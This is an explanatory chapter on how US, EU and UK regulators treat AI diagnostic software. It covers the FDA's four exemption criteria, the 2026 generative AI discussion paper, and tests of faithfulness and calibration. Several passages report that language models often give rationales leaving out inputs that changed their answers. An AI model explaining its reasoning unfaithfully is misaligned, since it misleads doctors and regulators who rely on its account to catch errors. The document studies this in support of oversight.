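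Software this accurate can still produce many false alarms. Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 statements, 50 of which are false, and the software is wrong 7.3% of the time for true and false statements alike. It would flag about 46 of the false statements and about 69 true ones, so most warnings would be mistaken. A doctor could still review 115 flagged statements much faster than 1,000, provided she doesn't learn to dismiss the warnings.

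For the woman with the swollen calf, a record checker might well have caught the wrong date for the swelling. A source checker might have passed the D-dimer claim, because the guideline does recommend the test for some patients. Neither program would have reported that the model left out the fever and the shadow on the X-ray, because both check only what the model wrote.

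## What regulators require and what they could verify

American hospitals can buy diagnostic software that no regulator has examined, as long as doctors can check the basis of its recommendations for themselves. Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. Software that qualifies is not legally a medical device, so the developer doesn't need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it.

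### The four US criteria

Software has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals or patterns, such as an X-ray or an ECG trace.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
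4. It enables those professionals to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is nonbinding guidance, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The FDA issued it on January 6, 2026, and replaced it on January 29 with a version that removes references to time-critical decisions from two pages. The correction is minor because the FDA still excludes time-critical uses under the fourth criterion.

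The first criterion depends on the form of the data. A program that reads the CT scan of the woman with the swollen calf is a device, but one that reads the radiologist's report of that scan can be exempt. A single blood test result counts as medical information, but the FDA treats repeated troponin readings over 24 hours as a pattern. DiagramNet would be a device because it analyzes heart sounds, no matter how clear its diagrams are.

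Under the third criterion, software may offer a ranked list of options but not a specific diagnosis. Taken literally, this rule would encourage developers to pad their lists with unlikely diseases. The FDA therefore uses enforcement discretion when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software is still legally a device, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements.

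One of the examples is a program that produces a differential diagnosis from a patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. It may show several diagnoses, or just one "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable". A health professional must review, revise and finalize the result. The example does not cover a program that reaches a definitive diagnosis from images or waveforms.

The software itself will often estimate how improbable the alternatives are. If a model assigns 97% probability to diagnoses that are correct only 70% of the time, it will show a single diagnosis for many patients who should have had a list. A regulator would have to measure the model's calibration to discover this, but software under enforcement discretion doesn't go through a review that would measure it.

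The FDA regulates decision support software for time-critical uses because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation, and because automation bias increases under time pressure. For example, it would not regulate a program that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would if the program predicted an event within the next 24 hours.

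The toy heart attack model from earlier sections closely resembles another program in the guidance, which uses ST elevation from ECG reports and cardiac enzyme results to identify possible heart attacks. The FDA classes that program as a device. A doctor could check the explanation {ST elevation} in seconds, but that would not make the program exempt. The guidance lists alerts for stroke and sepsis but doesn't mention pulmonary embolism, so software that flagged the breathless woman in an emergency department would almost certainly be a device too. The same language model might be exempt in a clinic for patients who have felt tired for months.

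### How a product fails the fourth criterion

To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers provide four things:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the medical information it needs, with instructions for obtaining it and requirements for its quality
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies
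- relevant information about the individual patient, including anything missing, corrupted or unexpected in the record

Developers can use another approach if it also lets professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA says the information should be easy to use and should put what matters most to the decision first. It also says some developers may need to test this with users.

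The guidance describes a program that suggests follow-up options after a routine mammogram. It uses the patient's record, including the radiologist's report, and its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The label states its purpose and its intended users and patients. Nobody has to act within minutes, and the professionals who use the program are trained to assess the studies behind it.

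The program still fails, for three reasons. It doesn't adequately disclose which information it takes from the record or the report. The developer doesn't say whether the training and validation data were independent, or how the cases varied by site, breast density and ethnicity, so a doctor can't judge whether the results apply to her patients. The program also doesn't show her which key variables influenced the recommendation. The FDA would therefore regulate it as a device.

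Another program in the guidance does similar work and can be exempt if it meets the fourth criterion. It analyzes family history, earlier mammogram results and whether the patient carries a BRCA1 mutation, then recommends that a doctor consider more frequent mammograms or an additional ultrasound. The developer of the failed program could probably meet that criterion too by disclosing more, without changing how the algorithm works.

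### Three explanations under the fourth criterion

A formal abductive explanation, a path through a medical knowledge graph and a language model's rationale would each give a doctor something to review.

| Explanation | What a doctor can review | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Formal abductive explanation | Recorded values that guarantee the output | The medical reason, and how well the model performs |
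| Knowledge graph path | Each link and its source | Whether the model used the path |
| Language model's rationale | Each claim about the patient or the disease | Influences that the model did not mention |

The formal explanation is the best answer to the complaint about key variables, but a doctor who saw only {ST elevation} would not learn that troponin and chest pain could also have guaranteed the output. The developer would still need to describe the training data, the validation studies and any missing inputs. Much of the work on larger networks involves images, and software that analyzes medical images can't be exempt anyway.

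The FDA advises developers to identify their sources, for example by giving the date or version of a guideline, and suggests showing how the patient's data match the guideline's criteria. A good knowledge graph path can do the first by giving a source and date for every link. But as the tests of QA-GNN showed, the path may have had little effect on the answer.

A language model's rationale is the hardest to assess. A doctor can check much of it, since it may include the woman's surgery and calf, a quotation from a guideline and the fact that no D-dimer is recorded. But the hint experiments showed that models often leave out an input that changed their answer. FDA also says that software remains a device if it bases a specific diagnosis on information that can't be verified as coming from well-understood and accepted sources. A company that builds on another developer's language model may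 not know enough about the training data to show that it came from such sources.

The FDA's guidance recommends no test of faithfulness, such as deleting a cited finding to see whether the output changes. The agency wants the clinician to see which inputs produced a recommendation and how the logic applied to the patient, but it assumes that the developer's account of these is true. If the software is exempt, the agency won't examine that account before the product goes on sale.

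This approach is defensible where a doctor can judge an argument on its merits. This is harder to do with the mammography program because it offers options without a full argument. A false list of "key variables" would therefore mislead the doctor about what to check. The approach also depends on doctors reviewing recommendations well enough to reject bad ones, which they often failed to do in the experiments on automation bias.

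### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

Regulators traditionally test software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. For generative AI, the range of both may be too large for this to be practical, according to a passage quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions about what to do instead. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change in policy, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

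The paper suggests rating risk on two axes. One is what the software does, which Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) divides into four positions: giving information, directing someone towards an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting autonomously. The other is the harm that could result from relying on an incorrect output. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if the software acts with the same independence in both cases.

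Assigning a clinical diagnosis counts as taking action, whereas giving a doctor a differential diagnosis to consider would presumably count as providing information. But Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, reports in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that the FDA treats directiveness as a continuum and judges it by substance. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an instruction to a patient less directive. By the same reasoning, a list that puts embolism first at 97% may direct a doctor more strongly than an unranked one.

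Whether users can check an output also affects where the software falls on the risk grid. The FDA may place software for patients higher on the consequences axis because patients often can't recognize a mistake. It is considering the same for measurements and signal processing, where users often can't verify the basis of the result. The fourth criterion addresses a similar concern when deciding whether software is a device, but on the risk grid, this concern would increase the amount of evidence a developer needs.

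The evaluation would resemble how doctors are assessed, starting with benchmarking, which the paper compares to an examination, and continuing with clinical confirmation, which is more like supervised practice. The developer would test the finished product, not just the language model inside it. Innolitics lists ten benchmark elements, several of which apply directly to a differential diagnosis, and developers would select those relevant to their product.

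| Benchmark element | What it would probe |
|---|---|
| Recognizing danger | Whether the software escalates urgent cases soon enough, without sending everyone to an emergency department |
| Calibration | False confidence about contested or outdated information |
| Gathering and analyzing information | Completeness of the differential, follow-up questions and settling on a disease too early |
| Robustness | Effects of repeated runs, paraphrases and a different order of inputs |
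| Subgroups | Performance across demographic groups, dialects and levels of literacy |

None of the ten elements directly tests whether the stated reasons produced the output. Robustness comes closest, since testing it involves changing the input and rerunning the software. But a robustness test checks that the diagnosis stays the same when "left calf swollen" is reworded as "swelling of the left calf". A test of faithfulness would also check whether the diagnosis changes when the input describes the calf as normal.

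Clinical confirmation could take five forms, in rising order of rigour:

1. running the software on past patients' data
2. running it alongside current care while hiding its output from the staff
3. having it assess actors who play patients
4. having clinicians judge its work on real cases
5. carrying out a prospective study, possibly a randomized trial

The FDA doesn't expect every product to need the last of these. When a question has no single correct answer, it suggests comparing the software with the consensus of a qualified panel or with a median clinician. Panels are only a partial solution, because qualified doctors can reasonably disagree. A language model could also judge the answers if it were independent of both the company selling the device and the developer of the underlying model.

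### Monitoring and master files

Even a thorough examination before sale can't cover everything a language model might write, and the model may change afterwards. The FDA is therefore asking whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring, as Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) first reported. Companies could repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and look for gradual declines in performance. A company that submits a predetermined change control plan with its original application could make agreed changes without applying again.

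Innolitics strongly supports this trade. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of the model on one group of patients, at a cost that can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring catches failures nobody could predict. The consultancy sells this kind of work, so it has an interest in the answer. It also doesn't account for the patients who use the product before monitoring detects a fault. If a model misses one embolism in 50 and a hospital reviews a tenth of its outputs, reviewers would see, on average, one miss for about every 500 patients with an embolism.

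In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) doubts that the FDA will let later data fill gaps in the original evidence. The agency has suggested this before, but in her experience it has been reluctant to accept it in practice. Lenz thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers, while the ideas for evaluation before sale appear to fit existing processes. She also notes that the paper doesn't explain how developers should specify what a generative product is supposed to do before they set a pass mark for it.

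The TEMPO pilot programme is a limited precedent. According to MedTech Dive, participating companies collect real-world data while exempt from the requirement for authorization before sale. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent.

Many products will depend on another company's foundation model, a large general-purpose model. That company's choices can affect when the product refuses to answer, how it formats its output and which version is running, as Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains. The company selling the medical product may have little access to information about those choices. If the developer updated the foundation model overnight, a hospital could get a different differential diagnosis from the same record the next day.

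The FDA suggests voluntary master files as a remedy. The foundation model's developer would give the agency confidential information about the model's architecture, the origin of its training data and its known failures in healthcare, and would commit to announcing updates. Device companies could then refer to the file, with permission, in their own applications. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that a file would not authorize the model for any medical use and that each company would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. The FDA acknowledges that model developers have little incentive to disclose so much.

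A master file could help a reviewer find out whether familiar test cases were in the training data. It would be less useful for judging a model's explanation of one patient's case, because knowing how the model works in general doesn't show whether it used this woman's swollen calf.

### Who should be responsible

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The most direct conflict is over who should answer for errors. Groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, since the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). ATA Action, a telehealth group, also wants manufacturers to be accountable, and it supports predetermined change control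 plans and trial schemes run jointly by federal and state regulators (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

This position is hard to reconcile with the fourth criterion, which exempts software because a doctor is supposed to catch its mistakes. Neither the developer nor the hospital can do all the checking alone. A developer can run thousands of altered records through its model, which a ward doctor can't do, but only the hospital can find out what happened to the woman after she went home.

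The AMA, the main professional association for US doctors, has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. Business groups also accept a risk-based approach but worry more about its reach. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but suggests refinements, and asks the FDA not to apply them to software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. It warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

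Similar disagreements came up in earlier consultations. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that AdvaMed, which lobbies for device companies, thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its routes to market. When the agency later asked about monitoring AI devices in use, MedTech Dive reports, patients wanted stronger reporting and medical groups said manufacturers should do the monitoring. Device companies opposed new requirements.

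In early November the FDA was still planning to develop a policy, which may take a long time. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. The FDA's new discussion paper doesn't specify which generative functions are devices, how much evidence each level of risk requires, or how the two axes relate to the three existing classes of device.

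Companies can apply under the existing rules in the meantime. In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a product that uses a language model to converse with users but follows a fixed protocol. Innolitics describes it as a narrow function that a clinician supervises. The fixed protocol makes the product easier to review because it limits what the product can do, regardless of what the language model writes.

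### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European law has no equivalent of the fourth criterion. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that provides information for diagnostic decisions is normally at least a class IIa device, so an independent organization has to assess it before sale. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and highest if it could cause death. A program that lists diseases for a doctor to consider could therefore be exempt in the United States and need an independent assessment in France.

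The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties. It treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs such an assessment. Developers of high-risk systems must state each system's accuracy and known limits, have it record events automatically, and make it transparent enough for users to interpret the output. They must also design it so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override an output.

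The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but only for a list of sensitive uses. The list includes triage of emergency patients but not diagnosis in general, so most diagnostic software falls outside it. If triage software sent the breathless woman to the back of the queue and the decision harmed her, she could ask the hospital to explain the software's role and the main elements of the decision. She would have no such right under the Act if a diagnostic program had ranked pneumonia above embolism. Even where the right applies, the Act sets no experimental test of whether the explanation is faithful.

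The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including these duties. The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed uses, such as triage, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The device regulation already applies. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to another part of the AI Act, so that most of the high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly.

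The United Kingdom has no general AI law of this kind. Its medical regulator, the MHRA, oversees diagnostic software under device rules from 2002, which put many programs in the lowest class and let their developers declare their own compliance. The MHRA plans to move more software into higher classes. It also runs AI Airlock, a scheme where companies and regulators test how AI devices might meet the rules. Stricter requirements for monitoring devices after sale took effect in June 2025.

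### The evidence behind authorized devices

Official authorization doesn't usually mean that anyone has shown a benefit to patients. By one 2026 count, the FDA had authorized 1,357 AI devices, and researchers had tested only three of them for their effect on patient outcomes. The rest may well have good evidence of accuracy. But a program can detect more clots on scans without preventing any deaths, for example if the extra clots are too small to need treatment.

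The route to market helps explain the figure. More than 96% of AI devices go through the 510(k) process, according to hospital association figures in 24x7. The company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which seldom requires a trial of whether patients live longer or recover faster. Medical Device Network reports that developers test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, methods that in the FDA's view are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing real-world conditions.

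The count leaves out exempt software, which nobody has to register with the FDA as a device. The agency therefore can't say how many American doctors use language models for differential diagnosis under the fourth criterion, or how often those models are wrong.

### What a regulator could test

A regulator could check much of this directly, often without seeing inside the model.

The simplest test uses held-out cases, which the developer has never seen. A regulator could collect the records of recent patients with diagnoses confirmed by a scan or later events, keep them secret and replace them regularly so that they don't end up in training data. Graders could check the reasoning with yes/no questions, such as whether every cited finding is in the record and whether the differential includes each dangerous disease that fits the findings.

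The number of cases limits what such a test can prove. If a model misses none of n embolisms, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true miss rate is about 3/n. A model that detects all 30 embolisms in a test could therefore still miss one in ten, and lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 embolisms. Some benchmarks in earlier sections had only 50 cases across all diseases.

A regulator could test a model's explanations by altering the findings they cite. Suppose the regulator takes 200 records in which the model ranked embolism first and cited a swollen calf. When the regulator changes every mention of the calf to normal and reruns the model, embolism loses first place in 12% of the records. Embolism also loses first place in 9% when the regulator reruns the original records, because the model's answers vary between runs. The swollen calf therefore affected the ranking in only about 3%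 of the records, although the model had cited it in all of them.

Since the other findings may be enough to put embolism first, the regulator could remove those too, separately and together, or measure how far the probability of embolism falls instead of checking whether the ranking changes. It should also have doctors confirm that each altered record still makes medical sense. The test needs only the finished product, so a developer couldn't refuse it by claiming that the model is a trade secret. For a small classifier with a formal explanation, a regulator that had the model could rerun the solver and check the proof itself.

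Regulators could use logs to answer questions that the written explanation can't. A useful log would record the model's version, the patient's data, any sources the software retrieved, the output and what the doctor did next, with a time for each. If the software retrieved a guideline only after it had produced the diagnosis, the diagnosis can't have been based on that guideline. A log can't show that a source retrieved earlier influenced the diagnosis, so the regulator would still need to run the model again without that source.

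A regulator could also test the assumption behind the fourth criterion. It could plant errors in some recommendations, as researchers have done, and measure how many of the correct and wrong recommendations doctors accept after reviewing the basis as the developer intended. If doctors accepted 95% of the correct recommendations and 80% of the wrong ones, the software would not be enabling much independent review, however complete its label. The FDA already says some developers may need usability testing, and planting errors would make that testing much more informative.

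Trials of patient outcomes are the most expensive option. Suppose doctors in ordinary care miss an embolism in 1% of breathless patients, and the software would halve this to 0.5%. A trial would need about 4,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. It would need more if it assigned the software to whole hospitals rather than individual patients. A health service could reduce the cost by introducing the software at hospitals in a random order and using routine records to compare missed embolisms, unnecessary scans and deaths before and after each hospital started.
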